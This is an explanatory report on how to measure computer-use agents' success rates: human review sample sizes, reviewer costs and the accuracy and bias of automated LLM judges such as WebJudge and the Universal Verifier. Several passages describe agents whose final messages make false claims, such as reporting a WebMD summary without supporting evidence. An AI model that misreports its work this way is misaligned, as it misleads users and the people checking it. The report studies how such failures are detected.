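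Reviewers can be expected to accept failed runs more often than they reject successful ones. A reviewer can miss a failure by overlooking a single detail, but she usually has to misunderstand something to reject good work. In OSReward, failed runs were also markedly longer than successful ones, and Sun and colleagues note that long runs are harder to verify.

Having three people vote helps if they make different mistakes. If each independently misses 20% of failures, the majority vote will miss about 10% (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104), and the reported success rate in the example would fall from 76% to about 73%. Voting helps little if all three skim the same long page, because their errors are then not independent.

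A company can measure its reviewers' false-pass rate by mixing known failures into the sessions they review. It can collect these failures by running tasks on a test machine, inspecting the resulting files and databases, and keeping the sessions in which something went wrong. If reviewers pass 10 of 50 such sessions, their false-pass rate is about 20%, give or take 11 points. The planted failures have to resemble real ones, because obvious crashes are easier to catch and would make the measured rate too low.

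### What a reviewer cannot know

Even a perfect reviewer sees only the request and the record, and so may miss a condition that the user had in mind but did not write down. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where the NeurIPS 2025 research conference is taking place. The conference had a second venue in Mexico City, and the user might or might not care if the answer left that out.

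The reviewer also can't see what happened after the session. The carrier may accept the request to deliver on Friday and still bring the parcel on Thursday.

Reviewers in a company may have less evidence than researchers do about changes that don't show on the screen. Lù and colleagues' annotators could open the test websites when the screenshots were not enough. A company's reviewer usually can't log in to a customer's account to see whether a setting was saved. She can check a price on a public page, but it may have changed since the session.

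The review form therefore needs a "cannot judge" option besides yes and no. Suppose reviewers read 200 sessions and mark 150 as successes, 40 as failures and 10 as impossible to judge. The company can then give only a range for the success rate in the sample, as with deleted or damaged recordings. Here the range is 75% to 80%, before any allowance for reviewers' mistakes.

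## How many sessions must be read, and what does that cost in money and time?

About 250 sessions are enough to estimate a success rate near 80% to within five points. Detecting a three-point difference in success rate between two versions takes more than 5,000. If each session takes ten minutes to read and two people read it, the estimate takes about 80 hours and the comparison about 1,750. Long sessions can take ten times as long to read, and reviewers must make new judgments for each new version of the agent.

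### The sample size for a success rate

If the success rate is p, the outcome of a session (1 or 0) has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average over n randomly drawn sessions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. About 95% of such averages fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the margin of error is

d = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

For a success rate of 80% and a margin of five points, n is 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 246 sessions. A margin of two points requires about 1,537, because n is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. A company that can't estimate the success rate can use p = 0.5, the value that requires the most sessions, which gives 385 for a five-point margin.

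The number of sessions the agent handled hardly affects how many must be read. An exact calculation lowers the 246 to 240 for a company with 9,000 sessions and leaves it at 246 for one with nine million. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a study of anomalies in agents' runs, has a corpus of 31,264 trajectories and an independent human reference set of 300. A simple random sample of 300 would give a margin of about 4.5 points at an 80% success rate, whatever the size of the corpus.

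The margin of error accounts only for chance in which sessions are sampled, not for reviewers' mistakes. If an agent's true success rate is 80% and reviewers mark a fifth of its failures as successes, reading 1,537 sessions will give an interval from about 82% to 86%. The company would do better to read fewer sessions and spend some of the money on checking its reviewers.

### Comparing two versions

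Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version has raised the success rate from 80% to 83%. Both rates are now estimates, so their variances add up. The company also has to decide how often it is willing to miss a real improvement. The usual choice is 80% power, which means that a study would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. For that, the difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and the number of sessions per version is

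n = 2.80² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

Confirming an improvement from 80% to 83% takes about 2,600 sessions per version, while an improvement from 80% to 90% takes only about 200. Human review can therefore confirm large improvements fairly cheaply, but developers often need to decide about small ones.

Reviewers' mistakes further increase the number of sessions needed. If reviewers mark a fifth of each version's failures as successes, the company will see success rates of 84% and 86.4%, a difference of 2.4 points instead of 3, and will need about 3,400 sessions per version.

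Monthly estimates from 246 sessions each would usually miss a three-point decline. Each estimate has a margin of error of five points, so the difference between two months has a margin of about seven.

### Ruling out rare harm

For severe harm, a company hopes to find no cases at all. If harm occurs in a share h of sessions, the probability of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − h)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of h at which this probability falls to 5%:

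(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − h) ≈ −3, and for small h, ln(1 − h) is close to −h. The limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers find no cases in 3,000 sessions, the upper limit is about 0.1%.

In the restaurant example, the company read 200 of the week's 9,000 sessions and found no severe harm. The upper limit on the rate of severe harm is therefore 1.5%, so there could have been as many as 135 severe harms that week. Finding one case in 3,000 sessions raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. To get a limit of 0.1% despite one case, the company would have to plan to read about 4,700 sessions.

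Reviewers can read far fewer sessions if they read only those in which harm is possible. Suppose the agent can cause severe harm only by paying, sending or deleting something, and it does so in 10% of sessions. If reviewers read 300 of these and find no severe harm, the upper limit on the rate of severe harm is 1% among them and 0.1% across all sessions. Reaching the same overall limit by sampling from all sessions would take 3,000. The overall limit doesn't hold if the agent can also cause severe harm in a way nobody thought of, such as giving a user the wrong dose of a medicine.

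### How long a review takes

The number of hours is

sessions × reviewers per session × minutes per reading/60

These estimates assume that each reading takes ten minutes and that two reviewers read every session. The total is then 82 hours for 246 sessions and about 1,750 hours for comparing two versions. No published study appears to have timed people giving verdicts on users' real sessions with a computer-use agent, so the evidence comes from research datasets.

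The closest figure supports the assumption. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours on the verdicts for OSReward. Six annotators shared 1,128 trajectories of up to about 100 steps, with three annotators reading each one, for a total of 3,384 readings. Two senior reviewers then examined 282 disputed trajectories together, and a further pass covered 373 candidates for a set of hard cases. If every reading took the same time, each took about ten minutes. Even if the later rounds took no time, the first-round readings averaged at most about 14 minutes. But the readers were graduate students who had tried out the software beforehand, and the runs had already passed an automatic filter.

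Studies of other agents give similar or somewhat higher figures. According to *Memento No More* (2025), someone who knows the field needs five minutes to read a failed run on office and tool-use tasks. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers took 8 to 12 minutes per run to look for fabricated information in industrial workflows. *Counsel* (2026) reports about 20 minutes for simulated customer-service jobs and 30 for data-analysis jobs with code, though its annotators were checking errors flagged by an automated judge. All of these reviews took far longer than judging a chatbot's answer, which took evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) less than a minute of active work.

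Long desktop sessions can take far more than ten minutes to review. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had a contractor record and review 850 tasks on Windows, Linux and Mac computers. The median task has 121 steps. People performed the tasks, so the recordings contain no agent mistakes, but reviewers still had to compare each one with an instruction. The contractor reported that the first review took 1.7 hours per recording and the second took 1.2 hours. The recordings average about 12 minutes, so the first review took nearly nine times as long as the recording itself. A narrower check, on how a recording departed from a closely related instruction, took 15 minutes. A company may not need a review as thorough as a benchmark's, but the difference between 10 and 102 minutes per session is too large to ignore.

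Part of the reason is the number of steps, which depends on the agent as well as the request. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fully completed similar shares of the same tasks (75% and 76%), but Sol took 53 steps on average and Sonnet took 109. A company that switched from Sol to Sonnet would give its reviewers about twice as many screenshots to read, for about the same success rate.

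Sessions in specialist software take longer to review or need reviewers who know the software. Someone who has never used a photo editor can't easily tell whether the agent changed the image or only its preview. Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept a separate pool of technical annotators for tasks that involved code or the command line.

The decisive evidence may also be a single detail. One of the AgentHorizon recordings has 115 steps in two graphics programs. The instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon. The person then recolored and exported the shape correctly, so the work looks finished unless the reviewer compares the shape with the instruction. A reviewer can stop reading when she finds such a mistake, but to pass a session she has to check that it contains none.

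### The price of labeling every step

A company may want to know how each step contributed to a result, not only whether the agent succeeded. Labeling steps this way for OSWorld-Pro took an annotator 5 to 20 hours per task. For every step, the annotator recorded which part of the task the agent was working on, whether that part was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the part. OSWorld-Pro contains 67,264 human labels on runs of 305 tasks, with an average of 55 steps.

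A second person labeled the same run without seeing the first labels, then compared the two sets. If the sets differed on more than 5% of the steps, the annotator had to revise the work. The whole collection took over 5,000 person-hours, or more than 16 per task. At that rate, 246 sessions would take over 4,000 hours instead of 82.

The labels were consistent, with a kappa of at least 0.85 for each of the four questions. But the annotators had a fixed list of subgoals, and the contractor had removed tasks with unclear goals. Finding where a run first went wrong is harder. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which collects long failed runs, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time. A company can save a lot of labor by having reviewers judge the outcome of every session in the sample but study the causes of only a few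 of the failures.

### What the hours cost

Published pay for comparable work is low. *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated users, paid trained annotators 50 yuan an hour, about $7. *MRMR* (2025) paid people with subject knowledge a base rate of $7 for writing and checking questions, and *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) paid students an effective €18.30 for labeling documents. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* assumed $15 an hour for people who carry out web tasks themselves.

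None of these rates is for reading users' sessions. Papers on computer-use agents often give no price for this work. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), for example, members of the research team labeled the trajectories as part of their normal jobs.

The table uses two reviewers per session and $15 an hour. The last column replaces the ten minutes with the 1.7 and 1.2 hours from AgentHorizon.

| Purpose | Sessions | Hours at 10 minutes | Pay at $15 an hour | Hours for long sessions |
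|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of 80%, within 5 points | 246 | 82 | $1,230 | 710 |
| Success rate of 80%, within 2 points | 1,537 | 512 | $7,700 | 4,500 |
| No harm found, upper limit 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 | $15,000 | 8,700 |
| 80% against 83%, both versions | 5,252 | 1,750 | $26,300 | 15,200 |

Besides paying reviewers, a company has to train and supervise them, settle disputes, and protect the screenshots. If it uses its own specialists, at an assumed $60 an hour, the review in the first row costs about $4,900 and the one in the last row about $105,000. Even at that rate, the first is cheap for a product with thousands of users. Money becomes a serious obstacle when the differences to be detected are small and the sessions are long.

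The work on AgentHorizon, including designing and recording the tasks, took 6,078 hours, compared with an original estimate of 1,960. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues attribute the overrun to extra rounds of review while the reviewers were learning to apply the same standard. A company should expect a similar overrun the first time, but it can keep the guidelines and trained reviewers for later rounds.

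### Why a new version needs new verdicts

A reviewer's verdict applies only to the trajectory they read. A new version of the agent might book the Friday dinner at another restaurant or notice the set menu. The old verdict can't show whether that booking would be right, so somebody has to read the new trajectory.

The estimate also becomes outdated even if the agent stays the same. The booking site may move its notices, and in December users may ask for office parties instead of dinners for four. Reading 246 sessions every month takes about 980 hours a year and costs nearly $15,000 at $15 an hour, not including any comparison of versions.

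For small differences, the delay may be a bigger problem than the money. Five reviewers who each read for 30 hours a week can finish the 82 hours of reading in about four days. Comparing 80% with 83% would take them nearly 12 weeks, or almost two years if the sessions were as long as AgentHorizon's recordings. New models come out faster than that. The reference list in *AgentHorizon* dates OpenAI's announcements of GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 to March and April 2026, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues were testing GPT-5.6 by September. A company that changed models at this pace would often finish a careful comparison after replacing both versions.

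More reviewers would shorten the wait, and a rule that screenshots must be deleted after 30 days may force the company to hire them. It would need about 14 people instead of five to finish 1,750 hours of reading in that time. However many reviewers the company hires, the new version still has to serve about 2,600 requests before there are enough of its sessions to read, and by then users have already run into its mistakes.

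### How to reduce the reading

A good tool for viewing sessions saves reviewers time without removing evidence. Sun and colleagues built a website that replays a trajectory one step at a time. Lù and colleagues, in their earlier work on web agents, showed the agent's reasoning and action next to each screenshot and marked the element the agent had used. Wang, Zhang and colleagues drew the action onto the screenshot, because a command such as "click(125, 61)" is hard to interpret otherwise.

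Going through screenshots is also much faster than watching a video in real time. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed an agent that was then among the best and found that it spent 75% to 94% of its time calling a language model to plan and to check its last action. One agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, and a recording would have shown an unchanged screen for most of that time.

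Summaries can save more, but if reviewers in a hurry read only the summary, they will miss whatever it leaves out. For example, "the agent opened the restaurant's page" omits the set menu. LongRCA Bench gave annotators factual summaries of each run, written by a language model, to help them find their way through the record, but required them to base their labels on the original.

A language model can also draft the labels. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs of coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total, and calls manual annotation alone prohibitively expensive. For each run, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with evidence for each one, and two people then read the whole run and corrected the draft. Their agreement was high, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94, but both started from the same draft, so they may have agreed partly because they accepted the same mistakes.

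A second person could also read only some of the sessions. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a second annotator labeled 30% of the runs of three computer-use agents, and a third settled the disagreements. For 246 sessions, this would reduce the work from 82 hours to about 53. The company would still learn how often its reviewers disagree, but nobody would correct mistakes in the other 70%. If one person read each session instead, the same 82 hours would cover 492 sessions and narrow the margin from 5 points to 3.5. Single reading is the better choice only if reviewers seldom make mistakes.

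Having the second person only comment on the first person's labels may not work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues originally planned to do this, but their reviewers, though good at pointing out particular faults, struggled to give comprehensive feedback on such long runs. The team therefore had reviewers label each run themselves first.

Many teams bring in a third reader only for disputed sessions. If two reviewers agree on 80% of 246 sessions, the third has to read about 50, and the total is 90 hours, compared with 123 if three people read everything. However, nobody rechecks the sessions on which the first two agree and are both wrong. When Sun and colleagues reexamined their 373 candidates for the hard set, they found 18 wrong verdicts left from earlier rounds. Choosing sessions by where a person and an automated judge disagree would save more reading, but a reviewer's mistake would then be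 missed whenever the judge made the same one.

A stopping rule can reduce the number of sessions that reviewers must read. Suppose a company will release an agent only if it succeeds in at least 197 of 246 sessions, or 80%. After the 50th failure, the agent can no longer reach 197, so the reviewers can stop. If the agent's true success rate is 60%, they will stop after about 125 sessions on average. Reading all 246 would lead to the same decision, but would give the company a more precise estimate of the rejected agent's success rate. The reviewers also have to read the sessions in random order, since starting with the longest ones would make failures appear earlier.

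Stopping a comparison as soon as the difference looks significant is a mistake, because each look at the data is another chance for a false alarm. If two versions are equally good and the company tests the difference five times at even intervals, with the usual 5% threshold each time, it will wrongly declare one of them better about 14% of the time. Using a threshold of about 1.6% at each look brings this back to 5%. The company can still stop early if the difference is large, but if the difference is only three percentage points, it has to be prepared to read up to about 3,200 sessions per version instead of 2,600.

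## Can an automated judge replace the reviewer?

An automated judge is a language model that reads a trajectory and gives a verdict. It can take over much of the reading, but it can't yet replace people as the basis for a success rate. The best judges match human verdicts about 90% of the time on some benchmarks. Their errors can still shift a success rate by several points, and less accurate judges shift it by 15 or more. A company can detect this shift only by having people read some of the same sessions.

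### What different judges read

WebVoyager's judge, from 2024, gives a language model the screenshots and the agent's final message, but not the agent's actions, and asks whether the task succeeded. By default, it includes at most the last 30 screenshots.

WebJudge, which *An Illusion of Progress?* introduced in 2025, works in three steps. A model first lists the key points of the request, such as the location and rating in a restaurant search. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those above a threshold. Finally, it reads the key points, the remaining screenshots and all the actions, and gives a verdict. Filtering the screenshots this way preserves important screens from the middle of a run without overloading the model.

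WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final message, because some agents don't write one and the messages often contain false claims that could mislead the judge. But when a user asks a question, the message is the result. If a shop's website gives a delivery date of 12 May and the agent tells the user 21 May, WebJudge can't detect the error.

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues published in April 2026, uses the screenshots, the actions and the final message.

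| Judge | Original model in the comparison | Screenshots | Actions | Final message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | all, or the last 30 | no | yes |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | the most relevant | yes | no |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | the most relevant for each criterion | yes | yes |

### The Universal Verifier, step by step

The procedure resembles the human review described earlier, with a language model doing each part. Applied to the invented Friday dinner request, it would go as follows:

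1. The model writes criteria from the request alone: find an Italian restaurant near the office, keep to $40 a head, and book a table for four at 7:30. Another call checks whether any criterion depends on another, so that one mistake doesn't cost points twice. Criteria that apply only under some condition get a mark.
2. The model scores the run from the agent's actions and claims, without any screenshots. The agent wrote that the booking was within the limit, so the price might get full points at this stage.
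3. The model rates how relevant each of the 24 screenshots is to each criterion. The page with the trattoria's menu should get a high rating for price.
4. For each criterion, the program keeps the few most relevant screenshots, preferring later ones when ratings are equal. The model writes down what each one shows. The notice about the $55 set menu should come up here.
5. The model removes conditional criteria that turned out not to apply and checks whether the others rested on a wrong assumption, such as that the restaurant takes online bookings.
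6. It scores the run again, and the screenshots now override the agent's claims. The price criterion loses most of its points. A large difference from the first scores suggests that the agent claimed something it had not seen.
7. A separate search looks for side effects that no criterion anticipated. It should find the welcome drinks.
8. The model gives the outcome verdict, then classifies the errors by type and by the step where they occurred.

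The model can repeat the last scoring steps several times. The program then takes the median process score and the majority outcome verdict.

The judgment depends on the model reading the small print in step 4. If it rates the menu page as irrelevant, or misses the notice on it, the later steps have no evidence to correct the agent's claim.

The Universal Verifier made 65 language-model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria. WebJudge would need 49, one per screenshot plus two, and WebVoyager's judge only one. Most of the calls can run at the same time, and a small model can rate the screenshots.

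### How often it agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the three judges on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, the small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labeled 140 runs on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, and Browserbase's annotators labeled 106 on Online-Mind2Web. The table compares the judges' verdicts with the human outcome labels.

| Judge (model) | Kappa, 140 / 106 runs | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
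|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.24 / 0.12 |
| WebVoyager (GPT-5.2) | 0.43 / 0.36 | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.44 / 0.26 | 0.22 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.12 |
| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.57 / 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa on both sets and seldom passes a failed run, but it rejects almost a third of the successful runs.

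With the newer GPT-5.2, the older judges passed fewer failed runs but rejected more good ones, and WebJudge's kappa on the 140 runs fell. The Universal Verifier did best among the judges using that model, so its design clearly helps, and Rosset and colleagues conclude that its advantage comes from the design and not the model. But it needed a strong model as well to reach a near-zero false-pass rate. When they ran the whole procedure with GPT-4o, the rate on the 140 runs was 0.36, not much better than the 0.45 of WebVoyager's judge with the same model.

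The claim that matters most for replacing reviewers is that the Universal Verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. Its kappa of 0.58 on the 106 runs is indeed close to the 0.57 between two annotators. However, the 0.58 uses labels that people gave after seeing the Universal Verifier's own verdict, while the 0.57 comes from people who had not seen it. The published rates make it possible to reconstruct roughly what happened when the annotators saw the verdicts:

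| Human labels | Successes among 106 runs | Kappa with the verifier | Verifier's false-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the verdict | about 29 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| After seeing the verdict | about 17 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The verifier passed about 15 runs. Its kappa of 0.58 is an average over three repetitions. When people worked independently in both comparisons, the verifier agreed with them less well (kappa 0.39) than they agreed with each other (0.57).

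That doesn't prove that the verifier was wrong, because annotators probably missed failures the first time, as the Porsche example suggests. If the revised labels are correct, the verifier is a strict but useful judge that marks about a third of good runs as failures, but if the first labels are correct, it marks most of them as failures. The true rate may lie in between. The sample is small under either set of labels, and with only 17 successes, a false-fail rate of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about 14% to 55%.

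Some of the agreement on the other set (a kappa of 0.64) may come from fitting the verifier to that set's 140 runs. Rosset and colleagues used those runs to develop the verifier, over 32 experiments in three weeks, and measured each new version against the same labels.

### What the choice of judge does to a score

In the same paper, the Universal Verifier rescored runs on three benchmarks that each have their own judge:

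| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate, own judge | Success rate, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |

On WebVoyager, Fara-7B completes three out of four tasks according to the first judge but fails most of them according to the second. GPT-5 scores higher with both judges, but its lead is 16 points with one and 33 with the other.

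People did not label these runs, so the lower score isn't necessarily the right one. If the Universal Verifier made errors here at the same rates as on the 140 runs, a true success rate of 55% would produce a score of 37.9%. With the error rates from the 106 runs, a true rate of 49% would produce that score. Both estimates are far from either judge's score.

### Judges on phones and websites

Newer studies report higher agreement. Wang, Gu and colleagues combined six judging methods with five language models and tested the resulting 30 judges on 931 Android trajectories. The judges matched the human labels on 76% to 91% of the trajectories.

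The best automated judge was a simple baseline designed by the team. It gives Gemini 3 Flash the request, the actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots, and asks for a verdict in one call. Its verdicts matched people's on 90.9% of trajectories. More elaborate methods did not consistently do better, and the two weakest both came from an existing benchmark. At about the same cost, a few fairly sharp screenshots worked better than many blurred ones. GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 sharper screenshots and 86.6% accurate with 192 blurred ones.

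This seems to contradict Rosset and colleagues, who credit their verifier's success to its many steps. The tasks may explain the difference, because nearly all the Android runs had at most 48 screenshots, so the plain judge could see every screen. Searching for evidence separately for each criterion may be worthwhile only in longer runs, or when an agent reports many details that the judge has to check. The Android study did not test the Universal Verifier, so nobody knows how it would have ranked there.

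In the Android study, the best judge matched the final label on 90.9% of trajectories, while two annotators agreed with each other on 88.4%. These figures don't show that the judge was better than a person, because they measure different things. People discussed the disputed cases, and the final label then matched one of the two annotators' verdicts. With two annotators per trajectory, each would match the final label about 94% of the time on average (88.4% plus half of the remaining 11.6%). This comparison favors the annotators, because their own verdicts helped determine the label. A fairer test would compare the judge with a new person who had no part in the labeling.

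*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 purpose-built iPhone apps containing the messages, bank records and travel plans of one fictional user. GPT-5.4 Mini read each complete trajectory and judged whether the agent had passed. On 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini's verdicts matched people's 89% of the time (kappa 0.77).

They also tried judging each screenshot separately, crediting the agent with a criterion if any screenshot seemed to satisfy it. Kappa fell to between 0.51 and 0.61, and the judge wrongly credited 188 criteria, up from 79. Under this rule, one misleading screen is enough to earn the points, even if a later screen shows that the agent undid its work.

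The highest kappa comes from *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 220 English and Korean tasks on live websites. Its judge first turns the screenshots into a written list of evidence, including details of images and icons. It then matches the agent's claims to items on the list and decides whether those items support the claims. On 126 trajectories, the judge agreed with people 91.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86. Kappa averaged 0.85 across three judge models.

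Agreement was between 89% and 97% with the written list, depending on the length of the run, and between 58% and 72% when the same model worked from the images instead. But the list can lose evidence. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the model had left the relevant detail off the list, so the later steps could not use it.

The kappa of 0.86 is not directly comparable with the others. Together with 91.3% agreement, it implies a chance agreement of only 36%, which suggests the labels had more than two categories. EVIDENT checks whether the agent completed the task, whether it saw the necessary evidence, and whether that evidence supports its answer. The best agent, Google's Gemini, appeared to complete 87% of the English tasks but met all three conditions on only 56%. In one case, an agent reported what the health site WebMD says about burnout, although its search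 had returned only loosely related pages.

A judge that checks evidence in this way could find false claims that a reviewer would accept because they sound plausible. But a correct answer without evidence also counts as a failure on the stricter measures. A company would have to keep these measures separate from the outcome verdict, or it would understate how useful its agent is to users.

### Where judges still lag behind people

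OSWorld-Pro, the desktop benchmark with human labels on every step, shows which parts of review are hardest to automate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 models answer the same questions as their annotators. The scores below are macro-F1, an average that gives "yes" and "no" labels equal weight, so a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common answer.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
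|---|---|---|
| Which part of the task was the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Was that part feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did it complete that part? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The model was nearly as good as a person at recognizing finished work, which is what the outcome verdict requires. It did poorly at recognizing when the agent's task was impossible, such as selecting a menu option that does not exist. People used the label "infeasible" 15.3% of the time, and the model only 5.1%. Letting the model reason for longer made this worse, because it became more likely to conclude that a solution existed.

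The process score depends on separating the agent's mistakes from obstacles outside its control. A judge that misses those obstacles would mark the agent down for the failures they cause, and engineers might spend weeks improving a model when the problem was a missing menu option.

The Android study also examined cases in which at least four of the five methods taken from existing benchmarks were wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such cases were successes that the judges rejected, often because they focused on the last screen when the agent had finished the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges accepted, usually because they overlooked a condition, such as the "nearest" parking lot, or counted a half-finished task as complete.

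Some evidence doesn't appear in screenshots. If a setting changes without any visible sign, even a judge that reads screenshots perfectly can't confirm the change. When results are stored in a readable database or file, a well-tested program is the better choice for checking them, as OpenComputer's comparison with a language-model judge showed.

### Why an accurate judge can give the wrong success rate

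Suppose a judge reads n sessions and gives P false passes and F false fails. Its accuracy is

1 − (P + F)/n

but its bias, the success rate it reports minus the true one, is

(P − F)/n

As with human reviewers, errors in opposite directions cancel in the success rate, although they add up in the accuracy.

In the Android study, people counted 52.8% of the 931 trajectories as successes. The error counts below follow from the precision and recall that Wang, Gu and colleagues report. The first two methods come from the phone benchmarks SPA-Bench and A3.

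| Method and model | Accuracy | False passes | False fails | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL | 80.1% | 176 | 9 | 70.8% |
| A3 by subgoals, Qwen2.5-VL | 80.0% | 98 | 88 | 53.9% |
| A3 by subgoals, GPT-5-mini | 78.1% | 26 | 178 | 36.5% |
| Plain baseline, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 67 | 18 | 58.1% |

The first two judges are equally accurate, but one overstates the success rate by 18 points and the other by 1 point. The most accurate judge overstates it by 5 points. The second and third rows use the same method with different models. A company that switched models in this way would see its agent's measured success rate drop by 17 points without any change to the agent.

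The second judge's errors cancel out in the overall success rate only because about half of these runs succeeded. It passes about 22% of failures and fails about 18% of successes. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, its estimate would be 76%, because there are few failures to pass by mistake and many successes to reject. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, its estimate would be 34%. Even within the study, its error averaged 8.6 points across the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, compared with 6.4 for the most accurate judge.

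The same thing happens in Rosset and colleagues' results. Their error rates imply that WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o would report a success rate of about 63% on the set of 140 runs and 64% on the set of 106. The rates based on human labels were 58% and 16%. On the first set, WebVoyager's judge was much worse than the Universal Verifier at judging individual runs, but its success rate was closer to the human rate than the Universal Verifier's, which would be about 40%. On the second set, WebVoyager's judge was off by almost 50 percentage points and the Universal Verifier by about two.

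A judge's rankings, like a human reviewer's, are more dependable than the success rates it reports. The SPA-Bench judge in the table overstated success badly, but its ranking of the 24 combinations had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking. The most accurate judge reached 0.97 and the worst 0.69.

Small differences in an automated judge's scores are still unreliable. In *StructAgent*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared their agent framework with three others on web tasks, using a judge modeled on WebJudge. StructAgent led the next best framework by 47.3% to 46.0% with one underlying model and by 52.3% to 51.7% with another. Slightly more leniency toward one framework's way of working could change the order. A fair comparison requires the judge to have the same error rates for both agents, and applying the same instructions to each doesn't guarantee that.

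### Cost and coverage

The practical case for automated judges is strong. In OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol labeled every step of 305 runs for about $250, or 82 cents a run. People had needed more than 16 hours to label each run. The smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost about 5 cents a run and was somewhat less accurate.

At these prices, a company could judge all of its 9,000 weekly sessions for about $460 to $7,400. Having two people review every session for ten minutes each would take 3,000 hours and cost $45,000 at $15 an hour. The judge could also finish within a day, so engineers would learn about a sudden drop in the success rate in time to withdraw the version that caused it.

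An automated judge that reads every session is especially useful for finding rare harm. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions end in severe harm, and the judge flags eight of them along with 1% of the rest. Reviewers who read the flagged sessions, about 108 in all, will find eight severe cases. If they read 108 random sessions instead, they would probably find none. The company still wouldn't know about the two cases the judge missed, so it could not take eight as the total.

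Judging every session also removes sampling error from the success rate, but not the judge's bias. A five-point bias is about as large as the margin of error for a sample of 246 sessions reviewed by humans, although that margin doesn't include the reviewers' own errors.

### Why people still have to read some sessions

All of these judges were tested on prepared tasks, which leave out many of the cases that are hard to judge. Online-Mind2Web filtered out ambiguous requests, tasks that no longer worked and websites that block bots. iOSWorld has one invented user, and people checked in advance that every task was possible. Real users send vague requests from cluttered accounts. No published study appears to have compared an automated judge with people on a random sample of real sessions.

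A judge that is accurate on one agent may also be less accurate on another. When WebJudge's developers tested it with o4-mini on Online-Mind2Web, it agreed with people on about 86% of runs. With the same model and benchmark, it agreed on only 64% of Fara-7B's runs. WebVoyager's judge had a kappa of 0.70 in its original test, as high as the agreement between people, but 0.13 on Fara-7B's runs. Part of the drop must come from the labels, which were made by different people under different rules, and the Browserbase annotators had also seen the Universal Verifier's verdicts. But Fara-7B may also produce more of the plausible failures that these judges miss, so a company releasing a new agent can't assume that error rates measured on earlier agents still apply.

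The judge and the agent may also make the same mistakes. If an agent overlooks the notice about the set menu because its model reads small type badly, a judge built on the same model may overlook it too. In iOSWorld, GPT-5.4 Mini was both the judge and one of the agents being judged, while the human check covered only Claude Opus 4.6. Jang and colleagues report that using other judges did not change their conclusions. This supports the ranking but does not show how often GPT-5.4 Mini marks its own failed runs as successes.

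*An Illusion of Progress?* argues that a model's preference for its own writing matters less here, because the judge mainly looks at screenshots of websites. That is a reasonable answer to favoritism, but the judge and the agent may still miss the same errors. Using a judge from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. For each of 17 failed runs in the Android study, most of the methods wrongly reported success with both GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL, so a vote between the two models would have passed many of those runs.

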